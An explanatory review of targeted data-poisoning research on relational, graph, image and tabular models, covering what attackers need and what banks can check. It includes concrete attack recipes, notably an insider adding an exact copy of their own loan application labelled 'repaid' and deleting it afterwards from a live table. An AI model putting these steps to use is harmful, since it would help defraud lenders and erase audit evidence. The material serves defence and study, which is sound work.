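*Structural Adversarial Attacks on Relational Deep Learning under Integrity Constraints* (Gany, Cautis and Maniu, 2026) studies an attacker who redirects foreign keys. The attacker knows how the bank builds the graph and trains the model but can change only the database. Every new reference must point to an existing tuple, each foreign-key cell must still contain exactly one reference, and the functional dependencies must hold. One budget limits the total number of changes.

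Gany and colleagues do not specify in their abstract whether they retrain the model after the edits, whether they attack single predictions or overall accuracy, or how large the budgets are. Their results are therefore evidence that a database attacker can disturb such models while obeying the rules, but not that this attacker can poison the training data against one chosen target.

They tested seven ways to choose the edits on *rel-f1*, a public database of Formula 1 results. Two picked edits at random, and the other five used gradients, which estimate how strongly each link affects the model's output. To compute the gradients, they multiplied the information passing along each link by a number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and measured how the output changed with that number.

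The gradient methods consistently did more damage than random edits on tasks where the model predicts a number, but their advantage was smaller on classification tasks. Gany and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage to predicted labels that rarely changed and to classification outputs that were more stable against small edits. The classification result matters more for an attacker who needs to change a tuple's predicted label. Any shift in a predicted number counts as damage, but a predicted label changes only if the score crosses a threshold.

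Finding the best set of edits is difficult. *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (2026) reports that *rel-f1* has nine tables, 74,063 tuples and 169,421 foreign-key cells that contain a reference. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁵ ways to choose ten of those cells, even before the attacker decides where each should point. Gany and colleagues note that the effects of separate edits do not add up, because information from different edits mixes as it passes through the network. An attacker who ranks single edits and takes the best ten may therefore miss a better combination.

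*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) treats edge rewiring as a continuous problem. Every edge gets a probability of being redirected and a score for each possible new endpoint. Gradient descent adjusts both, and the method then samples concrete attacks within the budget. The search considers every node as a possible new endpoint, whereas a foreign key can point only to tuples in one table.

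Among attacks that clearly edit the data before training, the closest are those on knowledge graphs, which store facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021) considers an attacker who adds false facts before training to force a chosen answer to certain queries without changing the answers to others. *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* translates every filled foreign-key cell into one such fact, so redirecting a reference corresponds to replacing a true fact with a false one. An attacker has more freedom in a knowledge graph, however, because they can usually add a fact without removing an old one.

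### Changed labels in citation graphs

Researchers have studied poisoned graphs most closely on citation networks, where the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and the model predicts each paper's topic. The target paper is usually in the graph during training, but without a label.

In 2018, it was unclear whether links would protect a prediction, because it would draw on several nodes, or let one false node corrupt the predictions for many others. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, published that year, introduced two kinds of attack on one chosen node. A direct attack edits the target's own attributes or links, while an influencer attack edits only other nodes. To be hard to notice, the edits preserve the graph's distribution of link counts and the combinations of attributes that normally occur together. Direct attacks still worked well when the attacker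 could see only 10% of the graph. Influencer attacks, which match the case of an unaltered target, needed more changes and a view of about 75% of the graph.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch et al., 2024) gives a partial answer by computing whether a given number of label changes can alter a prediction. A very wide neural network behaves like an SVM whose measure of similarity comes from the network. The method encodes the conditions for a trained SVM and the attacker's choice of labels in one mixed-integer program. If no permitted choice reverses the sign of the target's score, the prediction is safe against that number of changes. The answer is exact for infinitely wide networks and holds with high probability for sufficiently wide ones.

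One of their datasets contains the two largest topics of the Cora-ML citation network, with only 20 labelled papers. With one label changed, 79.1% of the most robust graph network's predictions were both correct and certified, compared with 22.7% for a neural network that ignored the citations. With four labels changed, or 20% of the total, no model had any certified predictions. Because the method is exact, this means that four well-chosen label changes are enough to alter any prediction.

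The result is less severe if the attacker must use the same label changes against many papers. The table shows the share of 50 test papers whose predictions stay the same under the most damaging set of changes. GCN and SGC are common graph networks.

| Changed labels out of 20 | GCN | SGC | Network without citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 88.8% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 63.2% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 49.6% | 40.0% |

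When a single set of four changes had to work against all targets, more than 40% of predictions still survived for every graph network that Sabanayagam and colleagues plotted. They consider this the more practical scenario. But if an attacker wants only one loan or payment approved, the relevant certificate is the one computed separately for that target, and it falls to zero at a budget of four.

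Links helped against attackers with small budgets on both measures. In artificial graphs, they helped more when there were more of them and when neighbours usually had the same label, but this advantage disappeared against strong attackers.

### Changed attributes, with and without labels

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar program for an attacker who changes attribute values but not labels. The budget limits how many nodes the attacker can change and how far each node's attribute values can move. The limit on distance makes it possible to certify some predictions even if the attacker can change every labelled node. No certificate would be possible if the attacker could overwrite those nodes completely.

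The attacker can also poison unlabelled nodes, because a graph network uses them as neighbours of labelled nodes. In a single table, changing unlabelled tuples has no effect, since an ordinary learner does not use them. The bank's merchants, for example, have no fraud label, but their attributes influence what the model learns about transactions.

Gosch and colleagues tested this on the same two Cora-ML topics, with 20 labelled and 1,215 unlabelled papers, by letting the attacker change 10% of the unlabelled ones. A network that doesn't use citations is immune to this attack, but nearly all the graph networks still made more predictions that were both correct and certified than it did, as long as the attacker could change attribute values by at most 0.1. Their higher accuracy and the protection from clean neighbours outweighed their added exposure to the attack. In artificial graphs, more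 links improved the certificates against small changes but made them much worse against large ones, presumably because a large error spreads to more nodes.

These certificates are not exact, and Gosch and colleagues found that the gap between certificates and actual attacks widened as the permitted changes grew.

### From citations to foreign keys

The results on citation graphs suggest that edits to unlabelled tuples in a database can affect a prediction through links, and that averaging over many clean neighbours protects the prediction against small edits. The specific budgets, such as four labels, depend too much on the size and shape of those graphs to apply to a bank's database.

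Links may also protect predictions less in a fraud database. In the artificial graphs, predictions withstood small attack budgets better when a larger share of links joined nodes with the same label. Papers usually cite papers on the same topic, but a fraudulent transaction may share its merchant with 59 genuine ones. A bank would have to measure how often linked transactions share a label before relying on this protection.

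Neither certificate covers redirected references. Sabanayagam and colleagues allow only label changes and Gosch and colleagues allow only attribute changes, so both keep the links fixed. Of the 15 earlier poisoning certificates that Gosch and colleagues list, only one applies to classifying nodes in a graph. It covers added nodes and their edges, but an attacker who redirects an existing transaction in a database removes one link and creates another.

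Size is also an obstacle, because the exact program of Sabanayagam and colleagues has three yes-or-no unknowns for every labelled node, and its running time can grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. Their 20 labelled papers need 60 unknowns, while the bank's 2,400 labelled transactions would need 7,200. They report that their method can handle graphs only up to about the size of Cora-ML, which has a few thousand papers. *rel-f1* is far larger, and *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* describes another public database, *rel-stack*, that is 57 times the size of *rel-f1*.

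A direct test on a database would be to choose one target tuple, change a few foreign keys without breaking the integrity rules, retrain the network, and classify the target from an unaltered copy of it and its neighbours. The test would then be repeated with larger budgets. The smallest number of changed foreign-key cells found to cause a misclassification would be an upper bound on the robustness of that prediction.

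## What decides whether the attack works in practice?

An attack may fail even when its budget is large enough in theory. The attacker also needs access to the table, information about the target and enough time before the prediction, and the bank may discover the changes first. The same attack with the same budget can succeed almost every time against one target tuple but rarely against another.

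### Easy and hard targets

The most detailed measurements of this difference come from images, not tables. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* tests attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes. The attacker knows the training images, the neural network's architecture and the training procedure. They may alter 500 of the training images (1%) but not their labels, and the changes must be too small for a person to notice. An attack succeeds only if the network assigns the target to one particular wrong class.

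In one test, the attacker tried to get each of 100 photographs of planes classified as each of the nine other classes, with eight attempts for each pair of photograph and class. Of all the attempts, 79% succeeded. All eight attempts succeeded for 59% of the pairs, and fewer than 40% succeeded for another 17%.

The main predictor of this difference is how consistently the network classifies the target correctly without an attack. The experimenters trained the network 100 times from different random starting points, with 40 passes through the data each time, and recorded how often it classified each test image correctly. They then attacked the 50 images in each class that it got right most often and the 50 it got right least often. For planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time against the first group and 94% against the second. If an image's predicted class keeps changing during training,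 the image probably lies near a boundary between classes, so a small shift of that boundary is enough to misclassify it.

Even before any attack, the network misclassified some of the easy targets almost every time. It classified one photograph of a car correctly only 3% of the time, and attacks on that photograph succeeded 99% of the time. Two other car photographs give a fairer comparison. Attacks succeeded 90% of the time on one that the network had classified correctly 68% of the time, and 22% of the time on one that it had almost always classified correctly.

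The difference between targets was largest at small budgets. The following success rates are for photographs of dogs.

| Altered training images | Most consistently classified targets | Least consistently classified targets |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 96% | 99% |
| 250 | 74% | 96% |
| 125 | 59% | 95% |
| 50 | 26% | 66% |

Consistency is a much weaker predictor for targets that are not at the extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success rate was −0.14 for the attack used above and −0.51 for another attack, so it accounted for about 2% and 26% of the variation in success. It also failed as a predictor on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. In one test, the attack succeeded 66% of the time against the most consistently classified images and 25% against the least consistently classified. The experimenters suspect that the network had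 too few images per class to learn from, which could also be a problem with small tables.

The paper proposes three other predictors. One measures how often the network gives its most common prediction for the target, right or wrong, so a defender can use it without knowing the true label. It correlated slightly less with success. The other two also take into account which wrong class the attacker wants:

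- **Poisoning distance** is the size of the smallest single training step that would make the network give the target the wanted label.
- **The budget bound** estimates the smallest share of poisoned data that could produce the network resulting from that step.

For each of the ten true classes, one wrong class was easiest for the attacker to obtain and another was hardest. Each of the two measures put these two wrong classes in the right order for eight of the ten true classes.

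The trained network's confidence in its prediction did not indicate whether the attack would succeed. In one test, the attacker wanted planes classified as birds, and the network was more than 99% confident on average about each of two groups of targets. The attack succeeded 47% of the time against the first group and 91% of the time against the second, even though the network was slightly more confident about the second.

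Confidence may be more informative on tables. In Alparslan's experiments, TabPFN had given the true label an average probability of 97% for targets that resisted one poison copy and 89% for those that flipped. Genuine duplicates protected targets more strongly. After five poison copies, TabICL still classified only 14 of 1,307 targets correctly, and TabPFN only 12 of 1,316. Eleven of the 14 and ten of the 12 had a genuine duplicate in the table. As with the photographs, other differences between targets mattered mainly at small budgets.

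### Are accurate models easier to attack?

In 2021, Gao and colleagues compared several learners on MNIST, the set of handwritten digits: nearest neighbours, logistic regression, a simple two-layer neural network, and convolutional networks, which are designed to recognize local patterns in images. They inserted copies of each target into the training data with the model's second most likely label.

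The models that were most accurate without an attack were typically less robust under it. Gao and colleagues suggest that complex models fit the training data more closely, so an attacker can more easily confuse them about a particular target. A nearest-neighbour model with many neighbours was slightly less accurate without an attack, but kept an accuracy of around 80% when the attacker could replace 100 of the 60,000 training images for each target. Dropout and a penalty on large weights, two common ways to prevent a network from fitting its data too closely, improved the simple network's accuracy without an attack but reduced it under attack.

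Alparslan's results on tabular data only partly agree with this. Logistic regression, the least accurate of his five models on average, was the hardest to attack, but the random forest, the second least accurate, was the easiest.

His results for individual datasets show more clearly that accuracy is a poor guide to vulnerability on tables. On seven of the 30 datasets, logistic regression had a higher AUC than the forest. On *hill-valley*, for example, its AUC was 0.949, while the forest's was 0.594, not much better than guessing. On all seven, one poison copy flipped every correct prediction of the forest but at most 6% of logistic regression's. How closely a model fits single tuples matters more than its accuracy, and on MNIST the models that fitted most closely were also the most accurate.

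### What the attacker needs

Studies of targeted poisoning make different assumptions about the attacker.

| Study | What the attacker may change | Target's values | Training table | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alparslan | whole tuples | known | not needed | not needed |
| Gupta and colleagues | labels | known | known | only the family of models |
| Suciu and colleagues | some attributes, no labels | all or some known | all or some known | varies |
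| *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* | small details of images | known | known | known |
| Gao and colleagues, default attacker | whole tuples | known | known | known, including its random choices |

#### Write access

Alparslan's attacker can overwrite any tuple in the training data, which few people at a bank should be able to do. He points out that an employee who records cases and their outcomes has an easier route if they also apply for a loan. They only need to add a case identical to their own application, with the outcome "repaid". Alparslan tested replacing tuples, not adding them, but the difference should usually be small in a table of 2,400 tuples.

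Companies often collect training data from several sources, so an attacker may be able to corrupt one of them without access to the bank's own systems. People who run the software that assembles the table can also decide which tuples the model receives.

Indirect access gives the attacker less control. For example, the attacker in Suciu and colleagues' study posts on Twitter to change how often certain words occur, but these posts unavoidably change attributes that count tweets as well.

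#### Knowledge of the target

An applicant knows the income and debt they declare, but may not know values the bank calculates or buys, such as a credit score. Suciu and colleagues report that security companies keep some attributes secret to make attacks harder. For example, a malware detector might combine publicly known attributes of a program with a private score for its reputation.

The attack can succeed even if the attacker guesses one value wrong. In the loan table, the target's nearest tuple is at a distance of 4.6 and the second nearest at 8.9. Two inserted tuples with the label "repaid" therefore win the 3-nearest-neighbour vote if both are closer than 8.9. The attacker could get the income wrong by 8,000 euros and still succeed. In a larger table, the genuine neighbours would usually be closer, so the attacker's guess would have to be more accurate.

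An inexact copy works against a random forest if most trees that sampled it do not separate it from the target. A small error in one value often won't matter, but a large error in an attribute that the trees rely on probably will. Alparslan used only exact copies, so his results do not show how quickly the success rate falls as the copy becomes less accurate.

#### Knowledge of the table

Whether the attacker needs to see the training table depends on the kind of edit. In the loan table, changing two labels flips the prediction if both tuples are among the three nearest neighbours. An attacker who picks two of the eight tuples blindly succeeds in 3 of the 28 possible cases, or 11%. Inserting two poison copies always works, even if the attacker hasn't seen the table.

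Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* that seeing the data can greatly help an attacker. They studied LASSO, a form of linear regression that selects the attributes that matter by giving the others a weight of exactly zero. The attacker adds tuples to make LASSO select an attribute it would otherwise leave out.

In any finite table, some irrelevant attributes correlate with the outcome by chance. If there are enough attributes, an attacker may need to add only a few tuples to make LASSO select one of the irrelevant ones. An attacker who sees the table can find that attribute, while one who knows only the population the tuples came from has to guess. Deng and colleagues prove that, for any budget, there is a problem in which an attacker who sees the table succeeds at least 99% of the time and an attacker who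 knows only the population succeeds at most 1% of the time.

The experiments also included attackers who saw only part of the data. Two of the tables contained gene measurements, one with 171 patients and 5,748 genes and the other with 187 smokers and 19,993 genes. Even an attacker who saw half of the tuples could not identify the most vulnerable gene. Partial knowledge helped more on MNIST, which has less noise.

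These results concern which attributes a model selects, and Deng and colleagues' initial results on classification concern the model's average error, so neither set measures attacks on one prediction. The proof also needs many attributes to hide the vulnerable one, and a loan table may have only ten.

Deng and colleagues argue that their result gives companies a new reason to keep training data private. Secrecy should help against attackers who must choose which existing labels or cells to change, but it would not have helped in Alparslan's experiments, because his attacker never reads the table.

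#### Knowledge of the learner

Alparslan's attacker also doesn't know which learner it is attacking and never sees a prediction before choosing how many copies to use. The attacker can't tell whether five copies are enough, because five almost always succeed against a random forest but usually fail against logistic regression.

More elaborate attacks depend more on this knowledge. An attacker without access to the victim's model can train a substitute and design the changes for it, but these changes may not work on the real model. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* cites a benchmark in which image attacks became much less effective under these conditions. Suciu and colleagues explain that an attacker with incomplete information may also overestimate the effect of the changes, because the substitute has weaknesses that the real model does not share. They still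 report that their StingRay attack worked for a range of attackers with limited knowledge or control.

#### Time before the prediction

To attack a trained model, the attacker must change the table before a training run and wait until the bank uses the new model. Gupta and colleagues include this order in their definition of the attack, and most other studies assume it. If the bank trained its model in January and will not retrain it until July, a poison copy added in March cannot affect an application in April.

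Waiting also means that the attacker must know the target's values months in advance. A person planning their own application can do this, but their income or debt may change in the meantime, so the copy is no longer exact. This problem is smaller when the bank retrains more often.

Tabular foundation models can remove the delay. Alparslan distinguishes between frozen and live contexts. A frozen context is a fixed set of labelled tuples that the bank uses for all predictions. With a live context, the model reads the tuples from a table that people are still editing, so a new tuple affects the next prediction. The attacker can wait until the target's values are final, add the copy and delete it afterwards. A nearest-neighbour model that reads from a live table is open to the same attack.

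Alparslan lists three ways of running foundation models that can involve a live context:

- The model runs as a function inside a database and reads a table directly.
- A software agent assembles the labelled tuples in response to a request in ordinary language.
- The system selects only the tuples most similar to the target from a larger table.

Selecting tuples similar to the target guarantees that the model will read an exact copy of the target. The copy then competes with fewer genuine tuples, but those that remain are the most similar to the target. Alparslan did not test which effect is stronger.

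### What the defender can check

#### Access and records

Alparslan recommends that banks treat permission to edit the table as permission to influence the model's predictions. Anyone who does not need to record cases should have read-only access, and the same care should apply to the software that assembles the data. But access control cannot exclude everyone, because an employee has to enter the outcomes, and that employee could be the attacker.

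The bank should record where each tuple came from and which version of the table it used for each prediction. Otherwise an attacker with access to the live table can remove the only evidence of the attack. These records don't prevent the wrong prediction, but they allow an investigator to find its cause, and the risk of discovery may deter an employee from attempting an attack.

The requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act include measures to prevent and detect attacks on training data and input data. Alparslan notes that the labelled tuples given to a foundation model resemble both kinds of data, and leaves it to lawyers to decide how the law classifies them.

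#### Duplicates

A bank can easily find exact poison copies if it knows which tuple they copy. Before each prediction, Alparslan's check searches the table for exact duplicates of the target. It found every poison copy at every budget, and it needs no model or threshold. It can also protect trained models if the bank keeps the training table.

The check also raised false alarms for genuine duplicates. Without an attack, it flagged 2.1% of the test tuples on average. The rate was below 1% on 26 of the 30 datasets, but it was 9% on *spambase*, 19% on *wine* and 29% on *mammography*. Tables with few distinct values would probably produce more false alarms, because unrelated people can easily have identical records.

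Even a false-alarm rate of 2.1% can be a burden if attacks are rare. If an attacker targets one in every 10,000 applications, the bank would have to investigate about 210 false alarms for each real attack. Alparslan therefore treats an alarm as a reason to examine a prediction, not as proof of poisoning.

Checking duplicates for conflicting labels would not solve this problem. A poison copy is often the only duplicate in the table, so there may be no genuine tuple whose label could conflict with its own. The more serious limitation is that the check finds only exact matches, so Alparslan expects it to miss a poisoned tuple that resembles the target without matching it exactly.

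#### Labels and outliers

A bank can check the labels in its table against independent records. A past loan labelled "repaid" should have a customer, a contract and a series of payments. An invented loan would fail this check unless the attacker could also falsify those records. The check is harder if the label is somebody's judgement, such as whether an insurance claim was fraudulent.

Filters that remove unusual training tuples are another common defence. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found that filters that stopped simple attacks failed against attacks adapted to them. However, their experiments measured a model's average error, not its prediction for one chosen target.

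#### A second opinion

A defender can also check the most vulnerable predictions more closely. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* suggests manual inspection, certificates, or comparing the predictions of several models. For tabular data, a random forest and logistic regression could be a useful pair to compare, because they react so differently to a poison copy.

This would cause more false alarms than the duplicate check. In Alparslan's results, the two models classified different numbers of targets correctly, and the differences for each dataset add up to 140. The models must have disagreed on at least that many of the 1,480 targets, or 9%, before any attack. Still, the comparison might detect attacks that the duplicate check would miss, because it does not depend on finding an exact copy.

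### Real cases

The examples that motivate this research are hypothetical. Gupta and colleagues imagine a loan applicant, and Suciu and colleagues imagine a software developer who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* describes a business that creates fake likes and comments so that a social network recommends its content to certain users. None of these is evidence that someone has poisoned a real training table to change the prediction for a chosen person or record. The experiments show that such an attack can work, but they don't measure how often anyone attempts it.

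A real attack could easily go unnoticed, because one wrongly approved loan looks like an ordinary prediction error. To show that poisoning was the cause, an investigator would need the table as it was when the bank trained the model or made the prediction. They would then have to find the false tuple and show that the prediction changes without it. They could not do this if the bank had kept only the application and the decision.
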